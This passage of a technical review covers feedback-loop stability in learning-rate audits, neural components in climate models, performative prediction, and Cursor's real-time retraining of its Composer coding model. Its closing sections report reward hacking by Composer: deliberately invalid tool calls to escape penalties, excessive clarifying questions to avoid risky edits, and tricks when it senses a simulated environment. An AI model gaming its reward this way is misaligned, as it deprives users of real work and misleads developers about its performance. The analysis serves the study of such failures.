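The test became informative after Cai and colleagues compensated for the negative curvature. In a typical case, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Many runs were this close to the stability limit, but training often moved away from it after a large cut in the learning rate and did not reach it when batches were small enough. When the learning rate peaked at 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use,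 and such runs finished with a higher loss.

### Disturbing training on purpose

Curvature readings only predict how training would respond to a disturbance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed real training runs and recorded whether performance recovered, a method they call perturbation auditing. Their tests included about 3,300 disturbed runs, some with simulated robots and others with language models of 124 to 774 million weights.

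In one test, the learning rate was multiplied by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training. A simulated running robot trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, never regained its performance, while robots trained with two other methods, SAC and TD3, kept learning. All three had performed about equally well before the disturbance, so a performance test then would not have revealed the difference.

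Zhang and colleagues also built a composite "meta-state" of the training process. A small model, trained on undisturbed runs, compresses several signals into a few numbers. They include how well gradients from different batches agree, how much performance has varied recently, and how performance has trended over a longer period. The meta-state deviation is how far the compressed numbers move after a disturbance.

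| Disturbance | Delay before recovery | Meta-state deviation | Spike intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate raised tenfold for ten steps | none observed | 3.22 | 5.01 |
| Random noise added to the weights | none observed | 3.60 | 6.98 |
| A tenth of gradient signs reversed | 113 steps | 8.35 | 219.30 |

The researchers conclude that meta-state deviations systematically precede collapse, but say they established this only in hindsight. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they caused the disturbances themselves. A monitor that reacts to a sudden tenfold change in the learning rate will do so before performance has finished falling. A useful monitor would have to give warning in runs that fail without a deliberate disturbance, and rarely raise an alarm in healthy ones.

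The definition of collapse is also loose. A run counts as irreversibly collapsed if its performance stays well below its earlier level for 100 steps, so a run that recovered after 113 steps could qualify. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs either, so it is hard to judge how typical its numbers are.

The claim that randomness protects training in both settings is doubtful too. For robots, Zhang and colleagues mean randomness in the choice of actions, but for language models they mean agreement between gradients, which is closer to the absence of randomness. Their evidence on much larger language models comes from developers' published reports of training incidents, not from deliberate disturbances. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that training methods with similar performance can differ greatly in how well they recover.

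### Using curvature readings

Measuring curvature routinely in large models used to take too much computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use critical sharpness, a measure that takes less. They try different step sizes in the direction of the next update, find the smallest that would raise the loss, and divide 2 by it. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Using this measure, they found that curvature keeps rising during the training of language models with up to 7 billion weights.

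An evaluator can use such a reading to estimate how much larger the next step could be before it overshoots. A value far above the limit, or one that stays above it for many steps, is a better reason to investigate than a value near the limit, which is no reason to stop a run. Bai and colleagues found that curvature along the gradient predicted spikes better than the largest curvature in any direction, so the direction of measurement also matters. No single reading can show whether the correction will arrive in time, so the evaluator has to follow the loss, the curvature and the optimiser's internal averages over many steps, or disturb a copy of the run and see whether it recovers.

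Curvature is also a property of the training loss rather than of the finished model's behavior. Kalra and colleagues measured the curvature of a model's original training loss while training the model further on mathematics. The model scored better on a mathematics test when the training steps were large enough to move it out of the region that the original training had found, and better on a test of general knowledge and reasoning when smaller steps kept it inside that region.

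## Learned components inside weather and climate models

A trained network with fixed weights can still be part of a closed loop. Climate models provide unusually clear examples, because researchers can test the network alone, then run it inside the loop and compare the results.

A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, often around 100 kilometres wide, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most clouds are far smaller than a cell, so the model estimates their combined effect with approximate formulas, called a parameterization. Researchers now train neural networks to replace these formulas, using data from simulations detailed enough to contain individual storms. The network takes the temperature and humidity at each height above one place and returns the rates at which clouds heat and moisten the air there. The rest of the model applies those rates,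 moves the air, and gives the network the new temperature and humidity, often 20 or 30 simulated minutes later. With 30-minute steps, this cycle repeats about 175,000 times in a simulated decade.

*A Fortran-Keras Deep Learning Bridge for Scientific Computing* (Ott, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) explains the standard terms "offline", for settings where a network's predictions do not affect its later inputs, and "online", for settings where they drive the simulation. An offline test on stored data is therefore a snapshot evaluation, and *climt-paraformer* (2026) calls such tests insufficient on their own.

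The atmosphere is chaotic. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive, so two nearly identical starting states lead to different weather within weeks, and an accurate simulator has to reproduce that divergence. The stability that climate modellers want is therefore numerical, meaning that a run continues without its values leaving the physically possible range. They also want correct long-term statistics, such as averages, seasons and variability. A simulation can meet both requirements and still respond wrongly when the oceans warm.

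### Finding the waves that grow

In 2020, neural networks often crashed the simulations they were part of, and nobody fully understood why. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, examined two families of such networks. The first learned from a near-global simulation with 4-kilometre cells, and its coupled run crashed after six days. The second consisted of two networks with the same architecture, each trained on about 140 million samples. One ran for years, but the other, which had received less tuning and learned from larger patches of simulated cloud, crashed every coupled run within 2 to 15 days.

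Brenowitz and colleagues do not report overall offline scores for these networks, but both families reproduced the main pattern in their training data, in which rainfall increases steeply with moisture. A network could simulate a single column of air accurately and still fail once it was coupled to three-dimensional winds.

To predict such failures, Brenowitz and colleagues analysed the network together with the air around it. They started from one state of the atmosphere and calculated how much a slight change in each input changes each of the network's outputs. These numbers form a matrix called the linear response function.

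They then connected this matrix to simple equations for gravity waves, in which air pushed upwards sinks back, overshoots and rises again. If *q* and *s* are small deviations in humidity and heat content, and *w* is the upward speed of the air,

∂*q*/∂*t* = −*w* ∂*q̄*/∂*z* + *Q*₂,  ∂*s*/∂*t* = −*w* ∂*s̄*/∂*z* + *Q*₁.

Here *z* is height and the bars mark the undisturbed state. The matrix gives *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the extra heating and moistening that the network predicts in response to *q* and *s*. A third equation completes the feedback loop by describing how heating makes air lighter, which changes *w*.

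For waves of a given length, all this combines into one larger matrix, which plays the same role as the loop multiplier but for about a hundred variables instead of one. The matrix's eigenvalues give each wave's growth rate and speed. Repeating the calculation for many wavelengths produces a list of growing waves to compare with the full simulation.

For the network that crashed after six days, one growing wave was about 6,300 kilometres long, travelled at 44 metres per second and doubled roughly every 13 hours. Earlier work had stopped this instability by training a network without upper-atmosphere temperature and humidity as inputs. This is consistent with the wave analysis, in which removing both sets of inputs left no growing wave faster than about 1 metre per second, while removing only one set left fast-moving growing waves.

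Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the trouble came from confusing cause and effect. Storms carry water high into the atmosphere, so moisture there is a good predictor of rain in stored data. Using this correlation improves a network's score in an offline test, which doesn't check the direction of causation. In the coupled model, however, the network can wrongly produce rain because the upper air is moist.

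The version that ran stably still had a stationary wave that grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every three days. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore count a wave as dangerous only if it grows and travels faster than 5 metres per second. This rule fits the first family, but they had coupled results for only two of the four combinations of inputs, and they already knew how those runs had ended.

In the second family, removing upper-atmosphere inputs did not help the unstable network, so Brenowitz and colleagues fed it 128 versions of each input with small random changes and averaged the outputs. The wave analysis predicted that the fast-growing waves would largely disappear once the changes reached about 16% of the input values. In the full climate model, no run lasted longer than 21 days with changes of 15% or less, but much longer runs became possible at 20%. The wave analysis therefore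 came close to predicting the level needed in the full model, even though it used only two dimensions and left out the Earth's rotation.

Still, nobody could have used the linear analysis as a test before any failure, because Brenowitz and colleagues chose the atmospheric state to analyse by tracing a crash back to where it began. Without the averaging, the analysis also produced impossible waves, faster than 300 metres per second, even for the network that ran for years. The growth rates apply only near the chosen state. Brenowitz and colleagues think that growing waves push the simulation towards the edge of the training data, where the network has to extrapolate and its heating rates can become arbitrarily large. The linear analysis can describe how the simulation approaches that edge, but not the final blow-up.

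### Does a better offline score help?

Ott and colleagues tested whether these failures occurred because the networks were not accurate enough. They trained 108 networks on the same kind of difficult data as the unstable network above, varying the size, training method and other settings. They then ran each network in the climate model until it crashed or completed five years.

Networks with lower offline error tended to last longer. The rank correlation between error and survival time was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order. An earlier network had lasted 128 steps on this problem, less than three simulated days, whereas the five best new ones completed all 87,840 steps. The choice of optimiser mattered most, and no network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent lasted beyond 1,000 steps. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between optimisers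 rather than a steady benefit from each improvement in accuracy.

Most of the networks that ran for months still settled into a wrong climate, often with temperature errors above 10 °C. Two of the five that completed the run kept their errors below 2 °C. Ott and colleagues found that the network with the best offline score was both stable and accurate, so offline testing was useful for choosing candidates. But only the coupled run could show which of the stable networks produced a realistic climate.

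In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for a network that calculates how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form inside the ICON climate model. They scored the network offline by *R*², the share of the variation in the correct answers that its predictions account for. A perfect score is 1.

| Training samples | Trainable weights | Offline *R*² | Time until the coupled run failed |
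|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 23,000 | 0.702 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | no failure in 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. Their table suggests that the offline score ranked the networks almost correctly, with only one pair reversed, but did not predict how long any of them would last. A difference of 0.07 in *R*² separated a network that lasted five days from one that lasted at least ten years, and nobody could have known where between those two scores networks became acceptable without running the coupled model.

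These networks also depended on safeguards that act while the simulation runs. Without a rule that prevents negative amounts of water, simulations crashed within days. With that rule they could run for several years, and adding a second rule, which keeps predicted rates within the range found in the training data, allowed them to reach ten years. The rules typically changed the output at fewer than one grid point in a thousand at each step, so the corrections that kept the simulations running would barely affect an average score.

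When the design changes, a network's offline score can have no relation to whether it survives online. ClimSim is a public collection of data for training networks of this kind, and a 2024 competition based on it judged about 700 teams on offline accuracy alone. *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides a packaged climate model for online testing. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 networks based on an earlier benchmark and the winning designs, and ran them all online. The networks covered six architectures and five training configurations, with three random starting points for each combination.

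Most of the 90 ran for four or five simulated years without serious drift, which would have been remarkable in 2020. But one configuration added inputs such as latitude and recent rates of change. This improved the offline score of every architecture, and had very different effects online:

- The Squeezeformer, which had the best offline scores of all, crashed within the first ten simulated days. It had been stable without the extra inputs.
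- Only one of three runs with another design, the Pao Model, reached the end.
- ConvNeXt, which had drifted badly without the extra inputs, achieved the lowest temperature errors of any architecture in this configuration.

Even networks of identical design could differ in stability. In one configuration, one of three Pao Models crashed midway through its fourth year while the other two kept running. Offline scores hardly varied between random starting points, so no threshold on the offline score could have identified the network that crashed.

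These results are compatible with those of Ott and colleagues. Offline error is a reasonable guide when networks are of one basic type and some fit the data poorly. It is much less reliable for comparing different designs that all fit well, because the outcome then depends on how each responds to its own errors. Lin and colleagues worked in a setting that was easy in some respects, with grid cells more than 1,000 kilometres wide and data from a single climate, so the high survival rate may not carry over to finer models.

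### Training through the loop

Another remedy is to train a network on the later effects of its predictions as well as on single predictions. Google wrote the equations for air movement in its NeuralGCM model so that a computer can calculate how each weight affects the predicted weather many steps later. Training runs the whole coupled model forward, compares the result with recorded weather, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A network that amplifies its own mistakes therefore has a larger training error, if the mistakes grow quickly enough to show.

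*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) trained the deterministic versions of its model on forecasts of up to three days and found that they could generally simulate the atmosphere far beyond that. An error that grows by 1% a day would be only 3% larger after three days, which is easy to miss among ordinary forecast errors, but about 38 times its original size after a year.

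A slow fault of this general kind did appear in NeuralGCM. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) traced some of the model's instabilities to a drift in global average surface pressure. A similar drift occurred when the equations for air movement ran without any neural network, so better predictions of clouds alone would not have removed it. Among other changes, the developers held the global average fixed during long runs. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) still used this correction for their 36-year simulations in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. Multi-step training has clearly helped, but the long runs also depend on this correction, which the developers added after earlier runs failed.

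Adding a little noise to the training inputs can also help. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) reports at least 20 stable years for networks trained this way. In the hybrid versions, the network also predicts its own error, and a conventional cloud scheme takes over part of the work when that predicted error is large. This addresses the extrapolation problem directly, but it relies on the network predicting large errors in unfamiliar conditions.

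Emulators replace the entire atmospheric model with a network. Many that forecast weather well become unstable in long runs, while those built for climate often stay stable. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) notes that this stability appears with many architectures and examines whether climate emulators' coarser resolution explains it. The longest run is from *ACE2* (2024), which simulated 1,000 years with the average conditions of 1990–2020 repeating every year. Its climate was nearly the same from one century to the next. An earlier version showed unrealistic changes in the seasonal cycle within 100 years, so a test of a few decades might not have distinguished the two versions.

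*ACE2-NEMO* (2026) extended the feedback loop by connecting the same emulator to a full ocean model that reacts to the emulator's output. The ocean model supplied conditions outside the emulator's training data. The 70-year control run was very stable overall, though the deep ocean tended to cool in most regions.

*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) argues that emulators eventually diverge on sufficiently hard problems and that no amount of training can fully prevent it. It makes an exception for systems whose statistics stay constant, where long stable runs are possible. A thousand identical years are such a case, so that result does not conflict with the paper's argument. The paper also recommends testing an emulator over the length of its intended use, which is more practical than asking whether it is stable forever.

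A proof of stability can sometimes replace open-ended testing. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) presents an emulator for which a measure of the state's size must fall on average whenever the state is far from normal, which rules out a blow-up. The paper stresses, however, that an emulator with stable runs and correct statistics may still not respond to a disturbance in a physically meaningful way.

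### Stable runs under a changed climate

The cloud network in ICON shows that a numerically stable model can still be inaccurate. Its ten-year run had almost exactly the right global temperature and no sign of drift, but clouds covered 68.5% of the Earth, compared with 63.5% in observations and 64.4% with the conventional scheme, and they were often in the wrong places. Lin and colleagues found errors common to all their architectures, including too little water vapour over the tropics, so agreement between several stable models would not have been evidence that they were right.

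Climate models also have to predict conditions that have not occurred yet. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models over 1978–2024, giving each the observed sea temperatures. Most matched the historical climate more closely than a conventional model did, though they had trained on much of the same record. The modelling groups then raised the sea temperature everywhere by 2 °C and by 4 °C. Physics-based models predict that the air warms more over land than over the sea. Two of the AI models roughly reproduced this, but three predicted that the land would cool.

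One of those three, cBottle, generates each state of the atmosphere independently, using the sea temperature and other inputs, so it has no feedback loop in which errors could grow. Its wrong answer must come from extrapolation, so even a proof that a model's loop is stable would not have prevented this failure. ACE2.1, a close relative of the emulator that ran for 1,000 years, also produced cooling over land. The rules of the comparison excluded carbon dioxide as an input, and Henn and colleagues think this explains why ACE2.1 underestimated past warming. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) trained a version on several carbon dioxide levels, with a simple ocean, and reproduced the resulting equilibrium climates well. Training data that cover the relevant change therefore seem to matter more here than the length of a stable run.

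NeuralGCM, which keeps the physical equations for air movement, has done better. Its original version departed from physics-based expectations at 4 °C of ocean warming. Chen and colleagues ran three 36-year simulations with a later version at each level of warming. Global temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in conventional models, but the upper atmosphere still responded differently. There are no observations of a world with oceans that warm, so agreement with conventional models is the best available check, though it would miss any error that NeuralGCM shares with them.

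Researchers can use past climates and seasons to check learned components against known answers. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator on a conventional simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns. Versions from later in training had lower average error on the usual tests but were not always better in the older climate. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) proposes using the difference between seasons as a stand-in for climate change because this requires no new data.

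Sarauer and colleagues in effect ran such a test, because their training data came from 12 days in January. After they tuned the coupled model to observations from both January and July, the remaining mismatch in January was 0.14 for both the neural network and the conventional scheme. In July it was 0.47 for the network and 0.21 for the conventional scheme, although the simulation stayed numerically stable all year.

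## Models retrained on data they have influenced

The networks in the climate models kept their weights fixed while the simulated air around them changed. With many commercial models, a slower loop changes the weights too. People react to a model's predictions, the developer records what they do, and the next version trains on those records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

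### Stable models and the convergence theorem

In performative prediction, the data depend on which model the developer chooses, whereas in ordinary training they stay the same. People react to a model with weights *θ*, and retraining on the resulting data produces a new model, *G*(*θ*). A model is performatively stable, or an equilibrium of this retraining loop, if *G*(*θ*) = *θ*. It is then still the best fit to people's behaviour after they have reacted to it.

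A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the model's own predictions. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one kind of toss, and heads comes up 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% raises the actual rate only to 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more heavily biased coin is easier to predict. A developer who picked the model with the lowest error after people had reacted would therefore favour models that make people more predictable.

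Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three constants:

- **Sensitivity**, *ε*, is the furthest that the data can move when the weights move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that the points of one must travel to match the other.
- **Smoothness**, *β*, is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when a data point or the weights move by one unit.
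- **Strong convexity**, *γ*, is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, which must be positive.

If the weights move by one unit, the data move by at most *ε*, the gradient changes by at most *εβ*, and the lowest point of the loss shifts by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For any two models, therefore,

‖*G*(*θ*) − *G*(*θ*′)‖ ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*) ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖.

When *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. The small-gain theorem uses the same reasoning; here the two factors are people's reactions and the training procedure.

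Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem is tight: if any one of its conditions is dropped, they can construct a case in which retraining never converges. Strong convexity matters even when people hardly react to the model. If the loss is linear, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny shift in the data can reverse the slope. Retraining then moves the model back and forth between the two ends forever. But the constants describe the worst case, so a particular system may converge even if *εβ*/*γ* is above 1.

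One test of the theory simulated a bank that retrains its credit-scoring model while applicants adapt to it. The applicants' records came from a public dataset, but a formula determined how they adapted. Each applicant changed features such as the number of open credit lines in whichever direction lowered the predicted risk, by *ε* times the model's weight on that feature. Retraining settled within a few rounds when *ε* was small and diverged when it was too large. The simulation confirms the mathematics for applicants who follow the formula, but it does not show how strongly real applicants react.

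### When slower updates help

The constants in the theorem measure the size of people's reaction but not its direction. A model with one parameter shows why direction matters. Suppose that when the model predicts *q*, the average of the resulting data is *a* + *eq*. The developer moves the prediction a fraction *h* of the way to this new average:

*qₙ₊₁* = *qₙ* + *h*(*a* + *eqₙ* − *qₙ*).

The stable prediction is *a*/(1 − *e*), and each update multiplies any deviation from it by the loop multiplier 1 − *h*(1 − *e*). For squared error and full retraining (*h* = 1), the theorem's condition is that *e* lies between −1 and 1.

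A traffic forecast can make itself wrong, because drivers avoid a road that they expect to be slow. Suppose a journey takes 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast, so that the stable forecast is 20 minutes. If the model predicts 24 minutes, drivers stay away and the journey takes 14. The fully retrained model predicts 14, drivers return, and the journey takes 29. The next two predictions are 29 and 6.5. Each retrained model exactly matches the average of the latest recorded journeys, so a snapshot evaluation on those records would find no average error. If each update instead moves the prediction only halfway to the latest journey time, the predictions run 24, 19, 20.25 and soon settle at 20.

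On a video platform, predicting a longer watch time can instead increase watch time, because the platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer. If *a* is 10 minutes and *e* is 1.5, full retraining raises the prediction from 10 minutes to 25, then 47.5, then 81. Moving only a tenth of the way at each update also raises the prediction to 81 minutes, but takes 25 updates instead of three.

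| People's reaction *e* | Update fraction *h* | Loop multiplier | Size of a deviation of 1 after ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 58 |
| −1.5 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | about a millionth |
| +1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 58 |
| +1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 9.3 |
| +1.5 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.6 |

The traffic model overshoots, but any update fraction below 0.8 keeps the overshoot from growing. In the watch-time model, whenever the prediction rises, the data rise further, so even a small update moves the prediction in the wrong direction. Slower updates only delay the growth, as Kokotovic and colleagues found for adaptive controllers whose gains drift the wrong way. Actual watch time would eventually level off, since the linear rule can't hold once people would have to watch a video all day.

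The update fraction also depends on how often the developer releases the model. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish updating a model's parameters from deploying it, because only deployment changes people's behaviour. Suppose each training step moves the traffic forecast a fifth of the way to the average of the current data. If the developer releases the model after every step, the loop multiplier is 0.5. If the developer takes eight steps on the same data before each release, the forecast moves 83% of the way, the multiplier becomes −1.08, and the loop is unstable. Less frequent releases can therefore destabilise a model, at least when people react fully before the next update.

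Real updates also use limited, noisy data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the extreme case in which the model takes one small step after each observation. In this analysis, the expected squared error shrinks to zero if *e* is below 1 and the steps shrink suitably over time. There is no lower limit on *e*, which agrees with the traffic example. If the steps stay the same size, the predictions keep fluctuating around the stable point by an amount that depends on the step size.

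Hardt also shows how to measure drivers' reaction from three successive models. The fully retrained traffic forecasts of 24, 14 and 29 changed by −10 and then by +15, and the ratio of the second change to the first is *e* = −1.5. A developer can therefore measure the reaction by retraining twice, whereas no test on recorded journeys would reveal it. This works only if nothing else changes between the two rounds. If roadworks begin then, the ratio reflects both their effect and the drivers' reaction.

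### When slower updates don't help

Regularisation, a penalty on large predictions or weights, can stabilise the watch-time model. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. In Hardt's version, the model minimises its squared error plus *δq*², so that full retraining gives

*qₙ₊₁* = (*a* + *eqₙ*)/(1 + *δ*).

This converges whenever the size of *e* is below 1 + *δ*, so a large enough penalty can stabilize feedback of any strength. With *δ* = 1, the watch-time prediction settles at 20 minutes, but when the model predicts 20 minutes, people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40. The penalty has made the loop stable at a prediction that is half the actual watch time, and a snapshot evaluation on current data would show this error immediately.

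Hardt argues that the videos still keep their ranking, which is often all a platform needs. That holds if feedback is equally strong for every video. But by his formula for unequal feedback, a video with *a* = 10 and *e* = 1.5 settles at 20, while a better one with *a* = 12 and *e* = 1.2 settles at 15. The platform would then rank the worse video higher because its audience is easier to influence. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that heavier regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

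A developer can also add data that the model has not influenced. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if such data make up a share *s* of the total, the factor in the convergence theorem falls to (1 − *s*)*εβ*/*γ*. In the watch-time example, any share above a third is enough for convergence. The platform could collect these data by showing some videos equally prominently to everyone, whatever the model predicts.

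The independent data may also change, however, as tastes or seasons do. Lee and Zrnic find that retraining can then follow the moving stable point, with a total error that grows with the distance the point travels. If independent data make up 40% of the total, the loop multiplier for watch time is 0.9. The model would then trail a steadily moving stable point by the distance the point moves in ten updates, much as the daily learner trails its drifting target. A loop that only just converges is therefore a poor choice when conditions change.

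Language models have a similar loop when they train partly on text that earlier models wrote. In Hardt's analysis, if a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's difference from human text shrinks by 10% each round, so about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds the same mixture each round, the improvement slows as the pool grows, and reaching the same point takes more than ten billion rounds. Both figures assume unlimited data. With finite samples, rare words and facts can also disappear from the generated text, a loss that Hardt's formulas do not include.

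### When no single model is stable

Organisations often act on thresholds, so a small change in a model can cause a large change in people's behaviour, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted risk of failing is above 50% and, as an extreme case, all pupils with help pass and all others fail. If the model predicts a 100% risk for everyone, they all get help and pass, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Then nobody gets help, everyone fails, and the next model predicts 100% again, so the cycle repeats and no prediction is stable. If each update moves the prediction only a tenth of the way towards the newly observed failure rate, the predictions still eventually alternate, but between about 47% and 53%.

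In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a system that chooses at random among all its past versions each time it makes a prediction. If the versions come from a suitable method, such as retraining on all the data collected so far, this mixture is approximately stable however people react, meaning that no single model would have a much lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

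The original method needs a very large number of deployments to reach high accuracy. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce this to roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the logarithm of the required accuracy. They had in mind platforms that can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The result is useful for a model with a handful of parameters, but a model with a trillion weights would need an impossibly large number of deployments.

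A model whose predictions run away can also be stable in this sense, because Farina and Perdomo confine the parameters to a fixed range. Suppose the watch-time model can predict at most 100 minutes. Its predictions climb to 100, at which point people watch for 160. The model then counts as stable because 100 is the best prediction it is allowed to make, even though it is an hour off.

Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can be infeasible. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once *εβ*/*γ* is slightly above 1, the general problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a fast method. This holds even with squared error and a linear reaction. A problem with one parameter can be solved in a line of arithmetic, but the hard cases have many parameters, each with limits on its value.

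Large neural networks do not meet the convergence theorem's conditions. Cai and colleagues found directions of negative curvature throughout language-model training, so the loss was not strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, emphasises that if any of the conditions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. Hardt partly avoids this difficulty by analysing a model's predictions instead of its weights, but he assumes that each round of retraining finds the best possible predictions. For a large model in commercial use, the main evidence on convergence is therefore what happens when a company repeatedly retrains the model on data it has influenced.

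### A coding model that learns from its users

Composer, the model that Cursor can update every five hours, learns in such a loop inside the company's code editor. As Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026, Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely the more reward it earns. Most of this training uses simulated coding tasks. The rewards in the additional "real-time" training come from real users, in a repeating cycle:

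1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the weights in the direction that the rewards suggest.
3. The new version goes through several test suites, including one called CursorBench.
4. If the tests find no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, and people's responses to it supply the next round of data.

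The retraining cycle is short partly so that each version can learn from data produced by itself or by a version close to it. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large amount of data to make progress.

A model must pass the tests in the third step before it can proceed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench as a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public sets, and the median request is only 390 characters. For each task, the model starts from a prepared codebase and prompt, with the surrounding Cursor software fixed at one version. This makes CursorBench a realistic test of coding, but it is a snapshot evaluation because no one learns to use the model differently during the test.

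At the fastest pace, Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days. If a useful behaviour became 1% rarer with each version, it would be less than a quarter as common after a month, so the gate also has to compare new versions with much older ones.

Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time and comparing the results. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived with 10.3% less delay. These are real improvements for users if they are not due to chance, but Jackson and colleagues report neither margins of error nor the length of the test. An A/B test also compares only particular versions among current users, so it does not show where another hundred updates would lead.

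### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor's Composer model uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes calls them incorrectly. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding. An attempt with valid calls earns −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less common, and invalid calls, which are never penalised, gradually replace them. Cursor solved the problem by keeping examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

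The other failure, asking too many clarifying questions, was harder to recognise because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking questions, since it could not be punished for code it had not written. With a well-designed reward, unnecessary questions would eventually lose more reward than they protected, and the rate of asking would settle. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk of their reward prevented the incentive from reversing, so editing rates fell steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour. They do not report what the evaluation gate measured during the fall, so the episode is not evidence that the gate failed to detect it.

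Slower updates would not have solved either problem because, as in the watch-time example, the updates were going in the wrong direction, and only changing the reward could correct that. As Cursor describes them, both failures came from how the company turned interactions into rewards. They could have happened even if users had never changed their habits, so the mechanism was not the one in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. The sensitivity *ε*, which measures how strongly Composer changes its users' behaviour, remains unknown.

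A developer could investigate this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on one version for several weeks. If these users keep working with the model in the same way while everyone else changes, the updates are the likely cause. The group would also give the developer a fixed baseline for measures such as the editing rate.

### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Both failures are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what the reward is supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases this risk, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and calculates rewards, but they argue that it also makes reward hacking harder to do undetected. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, with no check on that score from outside the benchmark. With real users, they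 write, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because users want their work done and complain when it isn't.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. This supports training on real work, which removes the difference between the training environment and actual use.

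The two failures fit the argument less well. Jackson and colleagues reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both cases the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Monitoring by Cursor's staff, rather than the users' responses in the reward, stopped the fall in editing.

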